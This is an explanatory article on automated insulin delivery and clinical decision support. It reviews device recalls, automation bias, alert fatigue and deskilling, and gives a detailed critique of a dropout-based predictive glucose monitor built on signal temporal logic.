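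Lal and colleagues also describe a trial with 16 adolescents at a residential camp. Each spent three days entering carbohydrates, three days giving only a rough description of each meal and three days not announcing meals at all. Time in range averaged between 80% and 83% in all three conditions. The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful difference, and three days at a camp is an easier test than a school term.

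Commercial systems are moving in the same direction. Early results from a feasibility trial in 24 adults suggest that the MiniMed Vivera algorithm may keep glucose on target without announcements (Bellini, 2026, in *Diabetes Dialogue*). Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature* reports that a system requiring no carbohydrate counts or manual meal boluses received European approval in January 2026. In October, most systems still depended on announcements of meals and exercise (Isaacs, 2026, in *Diabetes Dialogue*).

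An insulin pump's algorithm partly determines how well it controls glucose after an unannounced meal. In *The CRUMB study*, 20 young people ate breakfasts containing 30 grams of carbohydrate. After the unannounced breakfasts, users of the MiniMed 780G had lower glucose peaks than users of the Tandem t:slim X2. Participants already had one pump or the other, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed to this result. The breakfasts were also small, and a larger meal would be a harder test.

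Closed-loop control is limited by how quickly the insulin acts, and software cannot remove that limit. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* reports a small crossover trial that simulated missed meal doses. The faster insulin increased time in the target glucose range by 9.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

According to Lal and colleagues, the wearer of an insulin pump that needs no meal entries must still manage exercise, changes in the body's sensitivity to insulin, and equipment failure.

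### When the interface changes what the person meant

Wearers also enter doses, and the software can misrecord them. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) describes such a fault in the iPhone app for the Omnipod 5 pump. If a user held a finger on an entry field to magnify it while tapping a number, the app could enter the digit twice. The recall covered 174,013 units.

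Suppose someone wants 5 units of insulin, and the app enters 55. If they confirm the dose without noticing, they request eleven times what they need, which could kill them. A maximum-dose limit provides a second check. Omnipod's *Bolus Settings Quick Glance Guide* lists a maximum bolus among the settings that users can edit. With the limit at 10 units, the app should refuse 55 and any other single digit entered twice, since the smallest such dose is 11. With the limit at 25, it would allow 11 units instead of 1, or 22 instead of 2.

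A low limit is inconvenient for someone who sometimes needs 12 units for a large meal, and it does not catch errors earlier in the calculation. According to the FDA's record, the fault could also affect the bolus calculator and the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio. If a 5-gram snack is recorded as 55 grams, the calculator recommends 5.5 units instead of 0.5. That is well under a 10-unit limit, but the extra 5 units could lower glucose by 150 mg/dL. If a ratio of 8 grams per unit is recorded as 88, the dose for a 60-gram meal falls from 7.5 units to 0.7, which a maximum limit would not catch because the dose is too small.

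Decimal errors can also produce wrong doses that are below the limit. Fierce Biotech (2024) reported that the Omnipod 5 app for Android had not properly recorded decimal points, so someone who wanted 0.3 units might get 3. That dose would be dangerous for a small child, though ordinary for an adult. The FDA also recorded that the iPhone version did not recognise a comma as a decimal point. In both cases, a check against the wearer's usual doses would be more useful than one fixed maximum.

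The wrong person may also make an entry. The iLet pump, made by Beta Bionics, has a Limited Access Mode that requires a passcode to use the controls. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump, iLet Dosing Decision Software* (2026) reports that pressing some status bar icons on the locked screens bypassed the lock. Someone without permission could then announce a meal or stop the insulin.

Even after a parent locks an insulin pump, a four-year-old might press an icon and tell the pump that dinner is coming. The pump then gives insulin for food nobody will eat, and glucose falls. If the child stops delivery instead, glucose rises. The program may have an excellent model of how accurately the parent counts carbohydrates, but that model does not apply to the child's entry.

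The iLet's lock also failed in the opposite direction, by keeping users out. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) covers 4,580 pumps on which a user could remain stuck on the lock screen after sliding the unlock control. The pump continued treatment until its cartridge ran out, but the user could not announce a meal or change the cartridge. The program therefore received the same input from a locked-out user as from one who forgot to announce a meal.

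A missing alert can also make users wrongly appear careless. The FDA recorded a fault in the app for Dexcom ONE+ glucose sensors, which could stop reporting glucose after a hardware failure without giving its "Sensor Failed" alert. A log would show that the user did nothing, though the app had given them no reason to act. Instructions can also be wrong. According to the FDA, a Czech guide to a Tandem pump told users to check that the tubing was connected to the body when it should have said disconnected. Users who followed this step were in more danger of an unintended dose than those who skipped it.

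### Faults that a perfect user could not prevent

The FDA lists software design as the cause of the Omnipod digit fault and both iLet faults. It gives nearly the same cause, "Software Design Change", for a Tandem fault that involved no mistaken entry. Anyone separating interface failures from control failures therefore has to read what happened in each case.

The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes pumps that miscalculated glucose trends after losing contact with the sensor. The error occurred when glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, and could lead to too much or too little insulin. If glucose fell from 260 to 200 mg/dL during a gap, a pump that calculated a slower fall might give more insulin than the person needed, even if they had announced every meal correctly.

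Another fault in Tandem pumps could trigger an automatic correction bolus that the wearer had neither requested nor expected, and cause hypoglycaemia. RegDataLab (2025), which republishes the regulator's recall notices, attributes the fault to a software defect in pumps paired with the Dexcom G7 sensor. The recall covered 122,958 pumps. A confirmation screen for manual doses would not have prevented these doses, because the pump gave them automatically.

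Even when a fault lies entirely in the machine, the temporary remedy can rely on people. Tandem phoned customers affected by the sensor-gap fault and later asked them by email to switch off the automation immediately. With the automation off, the pump delivered insulin according to a fixed profile, and wearers again had to manage highs and lows by hand, making the adjustments that the software had been making. Anyone who missed the messages kept using the defective automation.

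The recall figures do not show which kind of fault is more common. They give the number of devices that might fail, and a fault in 174,013 apps may have harmed fewer people than a fault in a few thousand pumps.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to automated advice, either by following a wrong recommendation or by missing a problem that the software has not flagged. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* illustrates it with an imagined insulin pump in intensive care. The pump has managed patients with sepsis well before, but it fails to detect that one patient needs tighter glucose control. A nurse who has come to trust the pump may not notice. The guidance proposes that the pump explain its decisions and that clinicians be trained in how it can fail.

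Experiments give reason to doubt that either measure is enough. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which for example diagnosed pneumonia too readily in people aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray on which it based its advice, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI.

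Training did not prevent doctors from being misled by faulty AI advice in a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT as well as ordinary medical sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three cases. These doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

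The trial was small, and half of its cases included deliberately wrong advice, which would not happen with a commercial system. It had no group working without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than unaltered advice but not that doctors would have done better alone. It also did not include untrained doctors, who might have done even worse. A doctor with a real patient can order another test or ask a colleague, which gives more chances to catch an error.

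Experience partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time and the very experienced ones 45%.

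Such experiments measure how much harm an error does, and the overall effect also depends on how often errors occur. Suppose misleading advice always costs 11.3 points of accuracy and other advice always adds 2.9, as in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. If e is the share of patients for whom the advice is misleading, AI improves accuracy on average when

2.9·(1 − e) > 11.3·e

This holds as long as e is below about 20%, but the average can hide serious harm to a minority. If all the misleading advice concerns people over 80, younger patients get the benefit while the oldest get nearly all the mistakes.

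### Too many alerts

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts after they have received many, especially repeated or unhelpful ones. It leads clinicians to dismiss warnings they should follow, which is the opposite of automation bias, where they follow advice they should reject. The same person can make both errors. For example, a nurse may trust a pump's dosing but ignore its alarms.

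Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) measured the decline among 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in a patient's visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. The study was observational, so part of the decline may have another cause. For example, patients with complicated illnesses generate more reminders and leave the clinician less time to deal with each one.

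Alert fatigue complicates one of the York proposals. The imagined pump estimates a 70% probability that the patient needs a different dosing scale, makes the change and shows the clinician an "uncertainty marker". One such marker in a shift would probably get attention, but if markers appear for every third patient, nurses may soon learn to ignore them, even when the pump's probabilities are well calibrated. The designer has to decide how much uncertainty should trigger an alert. That threshold and the rarity of the danger both affect what share of the alerts are false.

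People who wear insulin pumps can develop alert fatigue too. Someone whose Tandem Mobi has given three false blockage alarms in a day has good reason to expect the fourth to be false. But because each alarm suspends insulin delivery, even a false one needs a quick response.

### Loss of skill

Under the York guidance, the pump hands over to a nurse when it predicts that it cannot control the patient's blood sugar. This fallback requires a nurse who can still manage blood sugar without the pump. Relying on automation can reduce a person's ability to work without it, which is called deskilling.

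The best-known clinical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced software that marks suspected growths on the video. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the software.

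The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This result is worrying, but skill loss is only one possible explanation. The study was observational, and patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also became busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period including those with AI, so doctors may have had less time or been more tired. In the same months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate without AI. Since such software usually increases detection, something other than lost skill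 may have lowered both figures.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. A change of habit seems somewhat more plausible. A doctor used to seeing a coloured box around each suspected growth may search the screen less actively on a day without boxes. If so, the effect might fade after a few weeks without AI. The study did not measure where the doctors were looking, so this is a guess.

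### A large trial in which AI helped

The strongest evidence for AI support comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is standard in Europe. In the AI group, software gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

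| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group did not have more false alarms, and interim results had shown 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, matter because they include cancers that the radiologists missed and cancers that grew quickly. The AI group had 12% fewer of them per woman screened, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

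The share of cancers found at screening overstates how clear the benefit is. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so finding them early may have helped. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so treating them would not have helped. Researchers will need longer follow-up to distinguish these possibilities.

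### Why the results differ

Dratsch and colleagues measured what radiologists did when a suggestion was wrong, while the Swedish trial measured the combined result of good and bad advice from a real system. Radiologists in the trial may well have missed some cancers because they followed wrong scores, but had a larger number of correct scores to make up for it.

The trial's workflow may also have helped. Its software directed the second radiologist to the riskiest tenth or so of the scale, where a second opinion was most likely to find something. In the vignette studies, the software instead proposed a diagnosis, which a clinician could adopt. But a single radiologist may also treat a low risk score as an answer and look less carefully at an image scored 2, which no second radiologist in the AI group would check.

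It could also matter whether clinicians make their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate in 7% of cases. That is far below the failure rates in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, perhaps because the experts had already committed to an answer. However, the two studies also differed in their tasks, participants and ways of counting errors, so the comparison is weak evidence for asking clinicians to judge first.

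None of these studies varied the workflow while keeping the software and the task the same. A screening programme could do so by randomising whether radiologists see the risk score before or after their first judgement. Until someone runs such a trial, the explanations based on triage and on the order of events remain conjecture.

The Swedish and Polish results can also both be right, because the studies measured different abilities. A radiologist may find more cancers with AI but, when it is unavailable, find fewer than before it was introduced. The Swedish trial did not test for this decline. Hospitals could monitor it by scheduling some work without AI, as the Polish centres did, but patients seen on those days would lose any benefit from the software. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in about 3 fewer patients per 100 when they worked without AI.

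## Predictive monitoring of safety requirements

A hospital that tracks its doctors' detection rates discovers a decline only after it has affected patients. A predictive monitor is a program that checks forecasts against a safety requirement while someone can still prevent a violation. An insulin pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so pausing delivery 25 minutes before glucose would fall below 70 mg/dL can help somewhat, but pausing it 1 minute before helps very little.

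Dong and colleagues built a monitor that uses a range of predicted glucose values at each moment. Following one forecast through their method shows what such a monitor calculates and how far to trust its warnings.

### From repeated runs to a flowpipe

The forecast comes from a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. Its input covers the past half hour in ten 3-minute steps and includes sensor readings, carbohydrates in meals, insulin doses and the time of day. The network predicts glucose at each of the next ten steps.

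An ordinary recurrent network always gives the same forecast for the same inputs, with no sign of how wrong it may be. Dong and colleagues therefore ran theirs 30 times on the same inputs, randomly dropping some of its connections each time. Each run gives a slightly different forecast. For each future step, the software calculates the mean θ and standard deviation σ of the 30 values and treats them as a Gaussian distribution, which gives a 95% interval of

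θ − 1.96σ to θ + 1.96σ

If the runs' glucose values 15 minutes ahead have a mean of 84 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 8, the interval is 68 to 100. The ten intervals in order form a flowpipe, which is meant to contain the wearer's future glucose.

There are four ways to disturb the network. Dropout acts on all of a neuron's connections together, while dropConnect acts on connections individually. Each has a Bernoulli version, which keeps or removes connections, and a Gaussian version, which multiplies their strength by a random number that averages 1. In this work, a "dropout rate" of 0.9 means that the network keeps, rather than drops, 90% of its connections.

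The justification for this procedure comes from Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. They showed that repeated runs with dropout approximate Bayesian inference, which keeps a probability distribution over many possible networks instead of choosing one. A recurrent network used in this way is therefore called a Bayesian recurrent network. But the spread of the runs reflects only uncertainty about the network itself. Gal and Ghahramani's formula adds a term for the variation that even a perfect network could not predict:

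total variance = variance of the runs + noise variance

Dong and colleagues describe calculating the variance from the runs alone. Suppose the runs have a standard deviation of 8, and the wearer's glucose varies around even a perfect forecast with a standard deviation of 12. The total standard deviation is √(64 + 144) = 14.4, so the interval should be 56 to 112, not the 68 to 100 calculated from the runs alone.

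The intervals may be even narrower. Dong and colleagues extended a method from *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ma, Stankovic and colleagues, 2020), and the printed formula in that paper divides σ by the square root of the number of runs. With 30 runs, the interval in the example shrinks to 81 to 87. This narrower interval shows how precisely the runs determine their average, but the wearer's glucose could easily fall outside it. Dong and colleagues refer to "the Gaussian distribution's confidence interval", which could mean either the narrower interval or the wider one.

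Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) give further reason for caution about dropout in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They fitted several methods to artificial curves with a gap in the training data. Two standard Bayesian methods correctly gave wider intervals in the gap, but the dropout intervals stayed about as wide as elsewhere. The networks were small and the curves simple, so the result may not carry over to glucose. If it does, the flowpipe will not widen when a wearer does something missing from the training data, which is when a wide flowpipe would be most useful.

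Evidence from people with diabetes supports the same conclusion. In *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, Tan and McBeth (2026) used recordings from 25 people with type 1 diabetes. The intervals produced by dropout were too narrow, and the stated uncertainty correlated at only 0.15 to 0.23 with the actual error in predictions half an hour ahead. For networks trained to output their own uncertainty, the correlation was 0.63 to 0.68. Tan and McBeth left out the noise term for dropout, which probably explains part of the difference. However, *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, concludes that dropout also underestimates the uncertainty about the network itself.

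### Always, eventually and until

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. It starts with simple conditions, such as G > 70 for glucose above 70 mg/dL. It joins them with "and" and "not", and with three operators that refer to time:

- **Always** (□) requires a condition to hold throughout a period. For example, □[0,30] (G > 70) requires glucose to stay above 70 for the next 30 minutes.
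- **Eventually** (◇) requires a condition to hold at least once. For example, ◇[0,30] (G > 100) requires glucose to be above 100 at some point in the next 30 minutes.
- **Until** (U) requires one condition to hold until another becomes true, which must happen within the period. For example, (G > 70) U[0,30] (G > 100) requires glucose to rise above 100 within 30 minutes without first dropping to 70.

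The robustness degree measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a requirement. For G > 70 at a single moment, it is G − 70. "Always" takes the lowest of these values over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest. For a forecast of 85, 78, 95 and then 110, "always above 70" scores 78 − 70 = 8, and "eventually above 100" scores 110 − 100 = 10.

The score for "until" is the highest result over all the moments when the second condition might become true. The result at each moment is the lower of the second condition's score at that moment and the first condition's lowest score up to then. In the example, the highest result comes at the last moment, where the two scores are 10 and 8, so the score for "until" is 8. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) explains robustness as the amount of noise a signal can tolerate before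 the verdict changes. With a score of 8, errors of less than 8 mg/dL could not turn "always above 70" from true to false.

A flowpipe contains infinitely many possible paths, and some may satisfy a requirement while others violate it. Ma and colleagues therefore developed STL with Uncertainty (STL-U), which has two kinds of satisfaction. A flowpipe strongly satisfies a condition if every value in the interval meets it, and weakly satisfies it if at least one value does. They suggest using strong satisfaction for safety requirements and weak satisfaction for softer goals, such as limiting energy use.

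The verdict depends on the confidence level. With a mean of 84 and a standard deviation of 8, the 95% interval extends just below 70, so the forecast does not strongly satisfy G > 70. At 90%, the interval is 71 to 97, so the forecast strongly satisfies the requirement. Ma and colleagues' software can calculate the level at which the verdict changes, which here is 92%.

Dong and colleagues added a robustness interval, which gives the score in the worst and best cases. They illustrate it with "glucose always above 70" and a flowpipe that drops below the limit. At each moment, the software subtracts 70 from both ends of the predicted interval:

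| | Predicted glucose | Robustness interval | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier moment | [60, 80] | [−10, 10] | Weak only |
| Later moment | [40, 65] | [−30, −5] | Neither |
| "Always" over both | | [−30, −5] | Neither |

The overall interval runs from −30, the lower of the two lower ends, to −5, the lower of the two upper ends. The forecast falls 5 mg/dL below the limit in the best case and 30 below in the worst. A monitor that reports only a failure would give the same output for this forecast as for one that might fall 1 mg/dL short. The score lets a controller respond differently to the two, and Dong and colleagues used it to adjust insulin doses.

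The upper end of the score range can be too high when a requirement combines several conditions. Suppose glucose has to stay between 70 and 180, and the predicted interval is [60, 190]. The method scores each limit separately and gives a score range of [−10, 120]. But the highest possible score is 55, which occurs when glucose is 125, midway between the limits. The lower end, which matters more for safety, is correct.

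### Choosing the width of the flowpipe

*Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that the quality of dropout's uncertainty estimates depends heavily on the dropout rate. Dong and colleagues tried different methods and rates on validation data and kept the combination with the lowest loss:

loss = −β × robustness term + (1 − β) × distance term

The weight β, which is unrelated to the rationality coefficient, was 0.5. The robustness term is the lower end of the robustness interval if the patient's actual glucose met the requirement, and the negative of the upper end if it did not. In both cases, the term is high when the whole flowpipe is well on the correct side of the limit. The distance term adds up how far the actual glucose was outside the predicted interval at each step.

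Suppose glucose is 85 and then 80, and must stay above 70. One setting predicts [78, 92] and [72, 88], which gives a robustness term of 2, a distance term of 0 and so a loss of −1. Another predicts [65, 105] and [55, 105], which gives a robustness term of −15 and a loss of 7.5. Both flowpipes contain the actual values, but the wide one would cause a needless warning. Dong and colleagues point out that choosing settings only by whether the flowpipe contains the actual values favours wide flowpipes.

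If the interval width could vary freely, however, minimising their loss would leave about 10% of actual values outside the intervals labelled 95%, rather than 5%. Widening every interval by 1 mg/dL at both ends worsens the robustness term by 1 and improves the distance term by about 1 for each step where the actual value was outside. With β at 0.5, widening therefore lowers the loss only if more than one of the ten actual values is outside on average.

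### Warnings for virtual patients and drivers

Dong and colleagues tested the monitor on 30 virtual patients (10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children) in a simulator that the FDA has approved for preclinical experiments. They simulated 85 days for each patient, using 70 for training, 5 for validation and 10 for testing, and trained a separate network for each age group. They cut the data into about 413,000 overlapping one-hour windows per group, each with half an hour of history and half an hour to predict. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so they provide much less independent evidence than 413,000 separate windows would. The test days came from the same virtual patients as the training days, so the experiment did not measure how well the monitor works for a new person.

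The baseline monitor used the same networks but checked only the mean forecast:

| | Warning time: mean only | Warning time: flowpipe | F1: mean only | F1: flowpipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.2 minutes | 23.0 minutes | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Adolescents | 9.2 minutes | 23.1 minutes | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Children | 10.6 minutes | 18.7 minutes | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The F1 score combines two kinds of error into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect. The flowpipe gave much earlier warnings in every group and a better F1 score for adults and children. The F1 score was worse for adolescents, especially for hypoglycaemia, where it fell from 0.57 to 0.48. Dong and colleagues suggest that adolescents were harder to predict because their simulated glucose varied more.

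The flowpipe monitor's F1 score for adolescents was probably lower because it raised more false alarms. The flowpipe always contains the mean, so the flowpipe monitor should warn whenever the baseline does, and sometimes when it does not. These extra warnings can lower the F1 score only if some of them are false.

For the same reason, a long warning time is weak evidence by itself. A program that warned constantly would give nearly the full 30 minutes of warning before every hazard. The baseline was also easy to beat, because it warned only when the mean forecast crossed the limit. A stronger test would compare the flowpipe with a baseline that uses the mean forecast and a fixed safety margin, for example one that warns whenever the mean falls below 80. This would show whether the flowpipe's changing width adds anything useful.

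The driving test used simulated cars following another vehicle on a straight road. Acceleration had to stay between −6 and 6 metres per second squared, and the network used 3 seconds of data to predict the next 2. For cautious drivers, the average warning time rose from 0.13 to 1.70 seconds and the F1 score from 0.15 to 0.87. For aggressive drivers, the warning time rose from 0.45 to 1.50 seconds and the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.90.

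A warning of 1.7 seconds would leave very little time for a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to brake. The drivers in this test were programs, so the test did not measure how people respond. The requirement also concerns smooth driving rather than collisions, so the attentive driver in the opening example would violate it by braking at 6 metres per second squared to avoid the lorry.

### What the F1 score counts as success

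In most tests of alarms, a "positive" is a hazard. Dong and colleagues instead treat satisfaction of the requirement as the positive class. Their formula is

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

Here TP is the number of safe windows that the monitor labels safe, FP is the number of hazards it labels safe (missed hazards), and FN is the number of safe windows in which it warns (false alarms).

Computing F1 with safe windows as the positive class can give a useless monitor a high score. If 50 of 1,000 windows contain a hazard, a program that calls every window safe misses all 50 hazards but has an F1 score of 950/(950 + 25) = 0.97. A program that catches all 50 hazards and gives 100 false alarms has a lower score, 850/(850 + 50) = 0.94. With hazards as the positive class, the first program would score 0 and the second 0.50.

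This particularly affects the adolescent results. Dong and colleagues found violations in 23% of the adolescent data. If the test windows had the same share of violations, a program that never warned would have an F1 score of 0.87, higher than either monitor. The score also gives missed hazards and false alarms the same weight, although failing to predict a severe low at night is much worse than needlessly pausing insulin. Reporting the two errors separately would be more useful than any single score.

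### A proof about the forecast

Dong and colleagues' soundness theorem shows that the flowpipe strongly satisfies the requirement if and only if the lower end of the robustness interval is above zero, and weakly satisfies it if and only if the upper end is above zero.

The proof starts with simple conditions and builds up to complex ones. If the lowest possible value of G − 70 is positive, every glucose value in the interval is above 70. If the lowest score across all moments is positive, the score at each moment is positive, so "always" holds. Similar steps cover "and", "not", "eventually" and "until".

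None of these steps uses the wearer's actual glucose, so the theorem guarantees only that the monitor has checked the flowpipe correctly. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (2023) states the missing condition, which is that the signal stays within its predicted intervals. If it does, the robustness interval contains the signal's true robustness. *pacSTL* (2025) gives this condition a probability by calculating robustness from sets of future states that have a stated chance of containing the real state. For Dong and colleagues' monitor, the equivalent would be the probability that glucose stays inside all ten intervals.

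### Ten intervals at once

Even if each interval has a 95% chance of containing the wearer's glucose, the chance that all ten do can be much lower. In 1,000 forecasts, each perfectly calibrated interval misses 50 times, so the ten intervals miss 500 times between them. If no forecast has more than one miss, 500 of the 1,000 glucose paths leave the flowpipe at some point. The guaranteed joint coverage is therefore only

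1 − 10 × 0.05 = 50%

If the errors at different steps are independent, the chance that a ten-step forecast has no misses is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If all the misses occur in the same 5% of forecasts, the chance is 95%. Glucose errors tend to persist from one step to the next, so the true figure is probably between 60% and 95%, but the guaranteed minimum for any pattern of errors is only 50%. With the 20 steps in the driving test, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero and the figure for independent errors falls to 36%.

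These figures assume that each interval actually contains 95% of outcomes. If dropout makes the intervals so narrow that they contain only 85%, joint coverage over ten steps is about 20%, assuming independent errors.

A path that leaves the flowpipe through the top cannot cause hypoglycaemia, so leaving the flowpipe is not always dangerous. If half of each interval's misses fall below it, the chance of staying above all ten lower ends is at least 75%. A wearer's glucose may also drop slightly below the flowpipe and still be above 70.

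The simplest way to improve joint coverage is to widen every interval. *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (2025) describes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of intervals. To guarantee 95% joint coverage over ten steps, each interval needs 99.5% coverage, which makes a Gaussian interval 43% wider. In the example with a mean of 84 and a standard deviation of 8, the lower end falls from 68 to 62. The Šidák correction, which the paper also describes, assumes independent errors and here gives intervals only slightly narrower than Bonferroni's.

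*JANET* (2024) warns that the Bonferroni approach can become too conservative as forecasts get longer. Methods that use the whole path can be less conservative. In simulations, the method in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) kept joint coverage close to its target over ten steps, with smaller regions than the Bonferroni method.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can give mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose a hazard occurs in 1 of every 1,000 windows, and the monitor detects 99% of hazards but also gives an alarm in 5% of safe windows. In 100,000 windows, the results are:

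| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 99 | 1 |
| No hazard | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, about 2%, are real. A forecast every 3 minutes would produce about 24 false alarms a day, though many would come in clusters that the wearer might experience as one alert. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.1%.

The same monitor's alarms would be right far more often on Dong and colleagues' test data. Hazards were present in 48% of the adult data, and at that rate about 95% of the alarms would be real. In the driving data, about 82% of windows contained a violation, so almost 99% of the alarms would be real. Tests with so many hazards can show whether a monitor detects them, but they give little indication of how often its alarms would be right in ordinary use.

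*Generalization of a Deep Learning Model for Continuous Glucose Monitoring–Based Hypoglycemia Prediction* reports similar error rates for a recurrent network tested on sensor data. When the network was set to detect 95% of severe hypoglycaemia, it gave false alarms in about 13% of the time windows without it. If severe hypoglycaemia occurred in 1 of 1,000 windows, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct.

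Alerts from an actual sensor also tend to be less reliable for rarer events. *Accuracy and Safety of the 15-Day CareSens Air Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* compared a sensor's alerts with a laboratory analyser. Within 15 minutes, the analyser confirmed 88% of the alerts for glucose above 250 mg/dL, 55% of those for glucose below 70 mg/dL, and only 12% of those for glucose below 54 mg/dL. The 12% is imprecise because it is based on 42 alerts. All these alerts came from current readings, without the additional error of a forecast. The pattern could be due to the rarity of the events or to the sensor being less accurate at low glucose levels.

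Waiting for two alarms in a row can reduce false alarms. If errors in successive windows were independent, the 5% false-positive rate would fall to 0.25%, and about 28% of alarms would be real. In practice the improvement would be much smaller, because two windows that start 3 minutes apart share nearly all their data and tend to produce the same error. Waiting also shortens the warning time by 3 minutes.

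### Early warnings and needless interventions

A monitor can warn earlier by using wider intervals, a longer forecast or a stricter limit, but each of these also tends to produce more false alarms. How many are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, and acting would prevent the harm, it is worth acting when

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of acting needlessly

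Suppose preventing a severe low does 60 times as much good as needlessly pausing insulin does harm. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever p is above 1/61, or 1.6%, so even the monitor with only 2% real alarms is good enough. Needlessly waking the wearer to eat sugar does more harm. If preventing the low does only ten times as much good as that harm, p has to be above 9%, so the same monitor's alarms don't justify waking the wearer.

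A short pause in insulin seems to do little harm. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* examined 52 automatic pauses in 10 people who did not need to eat anything. The pauses lasted 41 minutes on average. In the longer ones with a clear turning point, glucose rose by about 23 mg/dL. None of the 52 was followed by hypoglycaemia, but this does not show how many of the warnings were correct. When glucose stays above 70 mg/dL after a pause, the readings look the same whether the pause prevented a low or was unnecessary.

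Randomised trials can separate the two on average. The review *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* describes a 42-night trial of a program that paused insulin when it predicted low glucose. Among adolescents and adults, glucose fell below 60 mg/dL on 21% of nights with the program and 33% without it, but was above 180 mg/dL the next morning after 27% of nights with the program and 21% without it. This seems a good trade-off, since there were no serious adverse events and no significant increase in morning ketones, a sign of too little insulin.

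When a monitor alerts the wearer instead, the benefit depends on whether they keep responding. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review of alarms for children and adolescents, describes a common cause of false alarms at night. Sleeping on the sensor lowers the glucose concentration around its tip, so the sensor reports a low that the rest of the body does not have. The review also notes that researchers do not know how alarm frequency affects people's responses.

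Predictive alerts can work well in everyday use. *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance* found that users of a glucose sensor spent less time with low glucose when it had a predictive alert, and that few people switched the alert off. Time above 250 mg/dL also fell, so users did not seem to be avoiding lows by overeating.

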